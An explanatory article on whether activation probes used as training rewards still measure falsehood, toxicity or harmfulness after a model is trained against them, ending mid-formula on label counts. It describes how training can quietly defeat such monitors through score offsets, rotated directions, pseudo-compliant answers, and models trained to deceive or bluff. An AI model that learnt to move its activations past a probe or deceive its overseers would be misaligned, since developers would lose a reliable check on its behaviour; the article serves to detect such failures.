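# Checking that a concept readout still measures its concept after a model has been trained against it

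## What a concept readout is and how training can spoil it

A concept readout is a measurement of some concept, such as falsehood, toxicity or harmfulness, taken from inside a neural network instead of from its answers. The most common kind is a probe, a small classifier that turns the network's internal numbers into a score. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent, and then to monitor models for unwanted behaviour. In the last few years, several groups have also used probe scores in training, as a reward for honest answers or a penalty on harmful ones. A probe takes little compute to run, and it may detect behaviour that does not show in the text. The risk is that training can raise the score without a matching change in the concept it used to track. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a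 target.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it carries along a vector, often of a few thousand numbers. These numbers are the activations. In the transformer architecture, which most language models share, each layer adds its own result to the vector it receives. If $h^i$ is the vector that enters layer $i$ and $f^i$ is what that layer computes, then

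$$h^{i+1} = h^i + f^i(h^i),$$

a rule that *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) sets out for robot-control models with the same design. The running total has the name residual stream, and most probes take their input from it at one chosen layer.

A linear probe scores an activation vector $h$ by

$$z = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation in $h$, and $b$ is a single number called the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds $b$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $z$ is how far $h$ lies along it, up to scale and a shift by $b$. The points where $z = 0$ form a flat boundary meant to separate the two classes.

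Fitting a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use a typical method. They had a small language model respond to toxic internet comments, recorded its activations while it wrote up to 64 tokens, and averaged them into one vector per layer for each response. A separate text classifier labelled each response toxic or not. They then fitted a logistic regression to 500 such examples. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. They fitted a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on validation data.

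The probe learns whatever the labels mark, so here "toxic" means what one text classifier marks as toxic in responses like those the starting model produced. The averaging also hides where in a response the signal lies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead gives every token the label of the whole response and fits the probe to individual tokens. It also tests probes that first pass $h$ through a non-linear function $\phi$, so that $z = w \cdot \phi(h) + b$ and the boundary can curve.

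### AUROC, hit rate and calibration

People call a probe "accurate" based on different measures. Suppose a falsehood probe gives four false statements the scores 4, 3, 2 and −1, and four true statements the scores 1, −2, −3 and −4.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example (here a false statement) outscores a random negative one. The false statement has the higher score in fifteen of the sixteen pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A probe that guesses gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so calculating it doesn't require a threshold.

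The hit rate, or recall, depends on the threshold above which the probe flags a statement. With a threshold of zero, the probe catches three of the four false statements, a hit rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four true ones. Users often choose the threshold by the false alarm rate they can tolerate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) sets the threshold so that 5% of the negative validation cases score above it.

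A probe is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the concept is present, so that about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% are positive. A probe that outputs the base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot rank the inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Wehner and Fritz use "calibrating" more loosely to mean choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on 50 held-out samples, which does not change the probabilities.

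If we subtract 5 from all eight scores, their order does not change and the AUROC is still 0.94. But no score is above zero, so the hit rate drops from 75% to 0%. The false statement that scored 4, which the logistic formula turns into 98%, now scores −1 and gets 27%. A probe's AUROC can therefore hold up even when the monitor no longer flags anything at its old threshold. A high AUROC can also accompany a modest hit rate without such a shift, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds and the data in use may differ from the validation data. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a hallucination probe had a validation AUROC of 0.94, and the monitor built on it caught 56% of hallucinations at a fixed threshold on the trained model's own text.

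### Three routes from readout to training signal

The most direct route makes the probe's score part of the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. Wehner and Fritz add a penalty to the ordinary language-modelling loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, p_{\text{probe}}(h),$$

where $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probe's toxicity probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They hold the probe's weights fixed. The gradient runs backwards through the probe into the activations, and from there into the model's weights. The honesty and harmlessness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* work in the same way with a different penalty, $\max(0, 1 + z)$ for each token, which falls to zero once the score is at or below −1. A second term there penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output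 distribution has moved from the starting model's.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, each receives a reward that depends on the probe's score, and the update makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The probe supplies one number per response (or per step of a response), and no gradient needs to pass through it.

The remaining route uses the probe only to label data before training. For each prompt, Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses from the starting model and marked the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

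### The gradient and the term that drops out

The difference between a loss term and a reward becomes exact once one writes down the gradient. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, which the model produces with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ be the activations when the model processes that response, and let $r$ be the readout reward, for example $r = -z$. Training aims to raise the average reward

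$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r\big(h_\theta(x,y)\big).$$

The weights appear twice in this sum, in the probability of each response and in the activations that its reward depends on. The product rule therefore yields two sums. With the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, both become averages over responses that the model samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\, r(h_\theta(x,y))\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\, \nabla_\theta\, r(h_\theta(x,y)) \,\big].$$

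*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula, which holds whenever the same parameters affect both what a system samples and what score a given sample gets. The left-hand average, the output term, changes which responses the model writes. The right-hand average, the activation term, holds the response fixed and changes the activations behind it. For the linear probe with $r = -z$, the activation term equals $-\mathbb{E}_y[\nabla_\theta (w \cdot h_\theta(x,y))]$, so following it lowers the activations for the same words along the probe's direction.

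Ordinary policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, drops the activation term. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL* that the usual derivation assumes the reward does not depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. This holds for a reward from a unit test or a separate judge model, but not for one from a probe on the network being trained, which the software still treats as a constant. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) also uses a reward from the network being trained but, less commonly, keeps both terms, with equal weight.

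In the loss-term route, by contrast, the model writes a response and training then backpropagates through the probe, as in the harmlessness experiments above. The update from that loss follows the gradient of the activation term and gives no credit for the choice of words. This route should move activations past a probe faster, since it differentiates the probe's output with respect to the activations, which are what the model would have to change.

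Without the activation term, training no longer pushes on the activations directly, but they can still change. The same weights produce the words and the activations, so an update that makes some responses more likely also changes how the model represents them, and the next round of rewards depends on the changed activations. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the same text through the trained model and the starting model and comparing the probe's scores. An ordinary reward penalty was enough to make the scores differ, which they contrast with earlier work. Their experiments cover only one small model, but they show that a readout is not necessarily safe just because no gradient passes through it.

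### The network in training or a frozen copy

All of this assumes that the probe takes its input from the network being trained, which is not the case in many studies. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a model to leave out reasoning steps that are only for show. The model in training writes a response, a fixed copy of the starting model processes that text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues also ran their reward probes on the starting model.

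When the probe's input activations come from a frozen copy of the model, the reward depends only on the response, so the activation term is exactly zero and the ordinary policy gradient is complete. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful practice problems. It points out that, with a frozen copy, the model in training cannot raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe takes as input.

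A model trained against a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model can still raise its reward by writing text that the probe scores wrongly. Wong and colleagues distinguish between a model exploiting errors the probe already made on the starting model's activations and a model changing its own activations so that the probe makes new errors. A frozen copy prevents only the second. It also requires the developer to keep a second network in memory, and the readout measures how the starting model represents the finished text, not what the trained model represents as it writes. If the trained model has learnt something new and then writes the opposite, the starting model may be unable to represent that sentence as a lie.

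The phrase "trained on a probe reward" therefore covers two situations, and a reader needs to know which one a study used. Preference labels that come from the starting model's own responses, as in Wehner and Fritz, count as the frozen-copy case.

### Five outcomes

If the reward has gone up by the end of training, any of five different things may have happened inside the model, sometimes more than one at once.

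Training may have improved the behaviour and left the readout valid. Something like this seems to have happened in Wehner and Fritz's preference training. The share of toxic responses fell from 0.23 to 0.14, and the probe that had labelled the preferences still had an AUROC of 0.977 on the trained model's activations. Wehner and Fritz used one random seed and call their results noisy.

The scores may have shifted by an offset. If training adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, each score changes by $w \cdot c$, the same amount for every input. The order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is in the wrong place, as in the worked example above. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found this pattern when it held the probe fixed. Scores for harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones had crossed the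 boundary, but the two groups remained separable. The pattern can also occur without a probe reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined models that had learnt to bluff under rewards for checkable answers, using a probe for whether a problem's answer was derivable. The probe, fitted before training, was meant to give underivable problems negative scores. In one group of runs where the behaviour had collapsed, the average score for underivable problems after training was between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable ones. The AUROC in those runs was 0.92 to 0.99.

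Training may have rotated the direction that encodes the concept. Let $d$ be the average activation for positive cases minus the average for negative cases. The gap between the two average scores is $w \cdot d = |w|\,|d| \cos\alpha$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ is the angle between $w$ and $d$. If $d$ turns 60 degrees away from the probe, the gap halves. At 90 degrees the gap is gone, and the original probe is close to guessing at any threshold, even if a new probe would separate the cases easily. In the harmlessness experiments, probes refitted throughout training turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. But many directions can separate the same two groups in a space of thousands of dimensions. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to one unchanged model, each on different samples, and found little similarity between their directions. A wide angle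 between an old probe and a new one is therefore weak evidence that the concept moved, and a fall in the original probe's AUROC is better evidence.

After training, the concept may still be decodable but no longer drive behaviour. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to decide what to write, a distinction that Prasad and colleagues also draw. This seems to have happened to the bluffing models in *Honesty Is a Race*, whose activations still separated derivable from underivable problems almost perfectly, although their answers no longer respected the difference. In such a case, a high AUROC would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the concept still affected the model's answers. This outcome is also hard to establish, because finding out whether anything downstream depends on the activations requires intervening on them, not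 just measuring a correlation.

Finally, the behaviour may have changed into a form that the concept's labels never covered. In the harmlessness experiments, the labels sorted responses into harmful and benign, but training produced other kinds of response. At the checkpoints the researchers selected with continually updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Instead, the model often redirected the request, answering a question about bombs with a recipe, or gave what the researchers call pseudo-compliance, a response structured like a harmful answer but with placeholders or invented steps in place of the substance. The probe still scores such text, but nobody has checked what those scores mean. New forms of a behaviour can also be worse than the old ones. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model for inventing biographical facts, their probe caught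 a much smaller share of the inventions that emerged in training than of those it had learnt from.

### Obvious failure and quiet divergence

The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to notice. An obvious failure is a breakdown that routine metrics show, such as nonsense output or a collapse in capability. In the harmlessness experiments, some trained models answered harmful prompts with disrupted text, including repeated phrases and runaway lists of numbers, which simple automatic rules on compressibility and repetition could detect. These models kept at least 95% of their starting score on general benchmarks, so even this failure was obvious only to someone who looked at their answers to harmful prompts.

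In quiet divergence, the link between readout and concept weakens while the reward and routine metrics still look good. In the same experiments, when the probe was held fixed throughout, the probe loss fell to zero and the benchmark scores stayed roughly level. But the harmfulness of the responses, which a separate judge scored from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40. The researchers knew this only because they had kept that judge out of the training loop.

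## What to establish and set aside before training starts

Every check on a trained model looks for a change in how well the readout tracks the concept, so it requires knowing how well it did so before training. In the harmlessness experiments, the separate judge could reveal a divergence only because the probe had initially separated harmful from harmless responses.

If a probe meant to detect falsehoods actually measures something else, a developer could misread its results after training. The probe might fail on the trained model for reasons unrelated to the readout reward, and the developer would conclude that training had taught the model to hide falsehoods. Or it might keep its high AUROC because it tracks, say, the wording of the prompts, which training did not alter, and the developer would conclude that the readout was still valid. Good accuracy on held-out examples doesn't rule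 out either error, since those examples usually come from the same source as the fitting data and share its flaws.

### A game in which two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to isolate the problem. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code given in the prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change at random from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by tracking which letter the model is about to write.

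Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the bit that a good player would report:

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Labelled examples of deception are hard to get before anyone has caught the model deceiving, so a developer may fit a truth probe only on compliant contexts, where the model should answer truthfully. In this game, those are the ally trials. On these trials, the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so logistic regression on the same activations returns the same weights for either target. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or validating on them would not help, because the labels are identical there too.

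On rival trials, the two interpretations make opposite predictions. For a truth detector, the positive cases are the trials with bit 1. For a detector of the prescribed answer, they are the trials with bit 0. In any pair made up of one trial of each kind, one must have the higher score (a tie counts as half for each), so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

In the earlier example with eight statements, swapping the labels would turn an AUROC of 15/16 into 1/16. Jayabahu confirmed the identity at 751 combinations of model and layer, with a largest deviation of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, but this only checks the code, because the identity follows from the labels alone. A truth probe with an AUROC near zero is therefore also a nearly perfect detector of the prescribed answer. Reversing the probe's sign would rank the rival trials almost perfectly by truth,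 so it has not lost that information.

### Fitting on both kinds of context

The remedy is to include examples on which the candidate labels disagree. Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials alone with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, using the true bit as the label for both. The mixed probe cannot use the prescribed answer as a shortcut, because that answer gives the wrong label on every rival trial. Combining it linearly with the speaker's role does not help either, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer on ally trials and its opposite on rival trials. To fit the labels, the probe needs some component of the activations that carries the bit itself.

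The main test used Gemma-2-9B, Google's open-weight language model, after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The reward did not include any probe score. The trained model answered falsely on every evaluated rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training seeds, and the mixed probe had 1.000 in all three. Someone who saw only the first number could easily have concluded that the model had learnt to conceal the truth or had stopped representing it.

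The same reversal appeared without reinforcement learning. When Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B to deceive rivals, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.015 and 0.019, and the mixed probes again scored 1.000. A developer who tested the probe on rival trials before training would therefore have found the fault.

Aliasing does not always reverse the probe. Two reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In the models where the probe did reverse, ally-fitted probes at earlier layers still ranked rival trials perfectly. Aliased labels do not determine what the probe measures, so that depends on the model and the layer.

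The mixed probe had about 700 fitting examples and the ally probe about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the size of the gain from separating the labels is unknown. The game's answers are single tokens, while readout rewards usually score much longer responses. Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may also just be decoding a retained copy of the input.

Jayabahu tested this last possibility with a variant in which the model had to work out the bit from two quantities and a rule. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But in three attempts, reinforcement learning did not produce a model that reliably deceived rivals about an inferred bit, so the main result has not been shown in this variant. Mixed fitting also needs labelled deceptive examples, which a developer may not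 have.

An earlier case involves ordinary factual statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied why truth probes fitted on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They approximate the activation vector for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. If every fitting example is affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the data reveal only the sum $t_G + t_P$. A probe pointing along that sum separates true from false negated statements in proportion to $(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. It works if $t_G$ is the longer vector and reverses if $t_P$ is. Adding negated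 statements to the fitting data let Bürger and colleagues estimate the two vectors separately, and $t_G$ alone then separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

Which vector dominates depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $t_G$ about 0.1, but $t_G$ explained more by the middle layers. In Jayabahu's game, the problem appeared in the later layers instead. The test for aliasing therefore has to run at the layer that will supply the reward.

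A developer can estimate the extent of the problem before fitting anything. Suppose the model answers questions under an honest instruction and under a deceptive one, equally often, and the probe's label is which instruction it received. Let $d_h$ and $d_d$ be the shares of false answers under the honest and deceptive instructions. The label then agrees with "the answer is false" at a rate of

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big].$$

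For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Jayabahu measured false-answer rates of 0.118 and 0.688, which gives $\gamma = 0.785$. Only the remaining 21.5% of trials, where the model disobeys the instruction, can show whether a probe tracks the instruction or the falsehood. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a developer needs about 500 trials to collect 25 informative ones. If the model always obeys, no number of trials is enough.

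### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree

Refitting a probe can change its results drastically even when the model's weights stay the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions on how to treat rivals, fitted a probe on the ally trials from one reference wording, and froze it. For each of the other fourteen wordings, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on that wording's own ally trials, then scored the frozen probe and the new one on the same rival trials.

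The frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 across wordings, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the refitted probes' scores would suggest that some wordings cause the model to hide the truth. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model's behaviour does not explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores, which were 0.998 and 0.080 under two wordings that both produced false answers to rivals about 80% of the time.

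The same confusion can arise when comparing a starting model with a trained one. Refitting on compliant data changes the probe while training changes the activations, so a drop in the refitted score could come from either change. A frozen probe removes the first cause, but it can miss information that a refitted probe finds. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on the stated bit to a bit that the model had to infer, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores. The wording experiment covers one model and one token position, and Jayabahu did not test how much the result depends on the choice of reference wording.

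The fitting prompt also seems to be the main source of variation in other probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted 2,000 deception probes to one model, varying the prompt, layer, dataset and token selection. The instruction pair used for fitting explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained 2.7%. Their baseline probe scored 0.984 on one deception dataset and 0.374 on another, so a single average would be a poor guide to how well it measures deception.

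Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found something similar for directions meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. Directions built from the same pair of prompts on different halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different prompt pairs. Noël's directions are differences between average activations, which are probably more stable across samples than the fitted probes of Wehner and Fritz. Backup probes built from new examples under the same prompts may therefore be little more than copies of the original.

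### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. To prevent this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) first reduced the 2,048 activations per item to 16 dimensions for its 784 items. Control tasks measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its capacity to fit labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 that the real task uses, and each word kept its tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

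A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help. Anyone who plans to use a non-linear probe as a reward therefore has more to check than someone using a linear one.

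Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks and when they apply. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74.48% on a control task even though another test had ranked it as highly selective. It questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that such control tasks do not suit its character-counting probes, because a probe cannot count characters by memorising a label for each word.

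Concepts such as falsehood usually apply to a whole statement or response, so a simpler control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification in 13 models. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and about 0.33 (chance) with shuffled ones, so the probe is unlikely to have only overfitted. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the text, including unwanted ones. A probe that measured only response length would pass this test if false responses tended to be longer.

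A better control keeps the suspected shortcut but breaks every other link between the inputs and their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left position as a usable clue. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a harmfulness probe, a developer could shuffle labels among responses of similar length or on the same topic.

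The control also has to repeat every choice that went into the original probe. If a developer tries every layer and keeps the best one, even a meaningless direction will score above chance at some layer. Noël rebuilt a published evaluation-awareness measure, which keeps the best layer, after randomly flipping the labels used to define the direction. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The many studies that select a probe's layer by its validation score need the same correction.

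### Comparison with a classifier that sees only the text

A probe can pass a shuffled-label control and still depend on surface features, such as alarming words. The usual test is to fit a simple classifier to the text alone, typically using counts of words and word pairs, and compare it with the probe on the same examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common class.

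Some harmfulness probes do badly on this test. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on data like their fitting data, while word-count classifiers scored between 84% and 100%. Wang and colleagues then made the requests harmless but kept their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same requests to remove the characteristic phrasing, the probes mostly classified them correctly. These probes had learned how malicious requests in the datasets tend to be phrased.

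Activations add more for other concepts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a probe reached 0.97. The classifier did worse on sentiment because phrases such as "not bad" depend on how words combine. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found word statistics much weaker than its probe, and used prompted and fine-tuned language models as stronger text-only baselines. The most informative comparison uses examples with deliberately misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-based methods.

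A probe that does not beat a text classifier may still be useful as a monitor, but a reward based on it may mostly reward avoiding certain words, which a model can do without becoming less harmful. Beating the classifier is also limited evidence, since a stronger text classifier might have matched the probe. The comparison does not replace the test for aliasing. In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt states the bit, so a text classifier could recover it too, and the mixed probe's perfect score would not count as evidence of internal information under the rule above.

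### What to store

Once a probe has passed these tests, the developer should keep the following items. All should be fixed before the first training step except the matched run, which can take place alongside training.

- The original probe, with its threshold, bias, layer, token positions, averaging rule and any constants used to rescale the activations. The developer will later apply it unchanged to the trained model, to see whether it still ranks cases correctly and still flags them at the old threshold. The processing details matter because Noël found that choices which published descriptions left open, such as how to treat whitespace tokens and line breaks, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in an evaluation-awareness score.
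- The starting model's activations on a fixed set of prompts and responses, along with the exact text. Running the same text through the trained model shows how far the activations have shifted and whether the direction that separates the classes has turned. If the text differed, a change in what the model writes would be mixed up with a change in how it represents the same words.
- Several held-out probes for the same concept, fitted with different prompts, datasets and layers. If the original probe's scores improve after training and the held-out probes' scores do not, the model has probably moved past one particular probe without changing the behaviour. The developer should record each held-out probe's accuracy on the starting model, since a probe that was poor from the start cannot reveal much by failing later.
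- Gold-labelled data from several distributions, including cases where the concept and its likely substitutes disagree, such as harmless requests with alarming words or truthful answers given under an instruction to deceive. These labels provide the measure of behaviour that the readout must agree with, and they supply the data for refitting probes on the trained model. Part of this data should stay unused until the end, because a reserved set loses value each time someone uses it to choose between training runs.
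- A calibration curve for the starting model. To make one, the developer groups responses by the probability the probe gives them and records what share of each group the gold measure marks as positive. If the curve has moved sideways after training while the AUROC has held, the scores have probably shifted by an offset and a new threshold may be enough. A fall in the curve can also mean that the behaviour has become rarer, so the developer should store the score distributions for positive and negative cases separately as well.
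- A matched training run without the readout reward, with the same starting model, data, number of steps and other reward terms, and preferably with several seeds. Ordinary training moves activations too. Tuning without any probe in the loop turned the harmfulness direction by 17 to 35 degrees in the models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared. It need not damage the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for who wrote a text transferred across ordinary post-training with an average loss of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation, at the tokens of the text itself. The developer will run each later check on this model too, and attribute to the readout reward only the change that exceeds what the matched run shows.

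## Checking the readout against labelled behaviour

The most direct way to check a readout reward is to label the trained model's outputs. The developer samples outputs on prompts the model did not see in training, records the readout's score for each, and labels each with a gold measure, such as a panel of human reviewers, a fact-checking model with web search, or a program that detects the behaviour. The developer repeats this on the starting model to get a baseline. Labels collected before training can't replace new ones, because the readout may make different errors on the trained model's outputs. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

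Comparing average scores is not enough, because training aims to improve the average score whether or not the behaviour improves. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers built a reward from the internal features of a robot-control model and used it to choose among candidate movements, without any training. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four test episodes with either, while the unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the score can rise a lot without any improvement on the task.

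### Error rates before and after training

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 outputs from each model and the probe never flags a good output.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs, by the gold measure | 200 | 100 |
| Bad outputs that the probe flags | 180 | 30 |
| Bad outputs that the probe misses | 20 | 70 |
| Miss rate (missed ÷ bad) | 10% | 70% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are bad | 2.4% | 7.2% |

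The probe flagged 180 outputs as bad before training and 30 after, a fall of 83%. The true fall was 50%. The probe overstated the improvement because its miss rate rose from 10% to 70%, and an unflagged output is now about three times as likely to be bad. Since training did improve the model, someone who looked at a few outputs might well accept the probe's figure.

A higher miss rate does not by itself show that the probe's scores have become less reliable. Training against a probe removes the bad outputs that the probe can detect, so the remaining ones are mostly those it already missed. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that training changed only how often the model writes outputs with each score:

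$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, g(s(y)).$$

Here $s(y)$ is the score of output $y$, and $g$ is a function that favours good scores. The ideal solution has this form when reinforcement learning maximises the score under a KL penalty. For any one prompt, outputs with the same score keep their relative frequencies, so the share of bad outputs at that score stays the same. In the example, 20 of the starting model's 820 unflagged outputs were bad. At the same rate, about 24 of the trained model's 970 unflagged outputs would be bad. Adding the 30 flagged bad outputs gives 54 in total and a miss rate of 44%, even though the share of bad outputs at each score has not changed.

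If training instead made every kind of bad output rarer by the same factor, the miss rate would stay at 10%, and the share of bad outputs among the unflagged ones would fall from 2.4% to 1.1%.

Neither explanation fits the table, because the share of bad outputs among the unflagged ones rose. Either the model has learnt new kinds of bad output that score well, or its activations have moved so that familiar kinds now score well. The second is possible only if the probe read the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. The developer should report both the miss rate and the share of bad outputs at each score. Scores can also shift within the flagged and unflagged groups, so with enough labels the developer can split the outputs into ten score bands and compare the share of bad outputs in each with the calibration curve stored before training.

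### Which outputs to label

The developer should label more of the best-scoring outputs than a random sample would contain. Training pushes the model towards such outputs, so further training will probably produce more of them. The highest scores on an imperfect measure also tend to be too high. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the top-scoring of several candidates, uses this effect as a stress test.

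An unequal sample distorts the overall rate unless the developer reweights it. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 outputs from the trained model, scores all of them, which costs little, and labels 500 chosen at random within three bands:

| Score band | Outputs | Labelled | Bad among labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring tenth | 1,000 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 5 |
| Other unflagged outputs | 8,700 | 250 | 13 (5.2%) | 34.8 |
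| Flagged outputs | 300 | 50 | 50 (100%) | 6 |

The weight is the number of outputs in the band divided by the number labelled, so each labelled output in the middle band stands for 34.8 outputs. Without weights, the bad rate would seem to be 113 out of 500, or 22.6%. With them, it is

$$\frac{5 \times 50 + 34.8 \times 13 + 6 \times 50}{10{,}000} \approx 10.0\%.$$

The first two terms are the misses, which make up 70% of the bad outputs, as in the earlier example. The standard error of the overall rate is about 1.3 percentage points, roughly what 500 random labels would give. But the best-scoring band now has 200 labels instead of about 50, which halves the uncertainty there. Outputs in this band are about five times as likely to be bad as those in the middle band. If the readout were still valid, the bad rate should fall as the score improves, so this reversal suggests the readout may no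 longer be valid, which the overall rate alone would not show.

Whoever assigns the labels should not see the readout's score or know which model wrote the output. Otherwise, they may judge high-scoring outputs more leniently, and the labels would no longer be independent of the readout.

### How many labels

The number of labels depends on the smallest change that the developer wants to detect. To distinguish a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each checkpoint needs about

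$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

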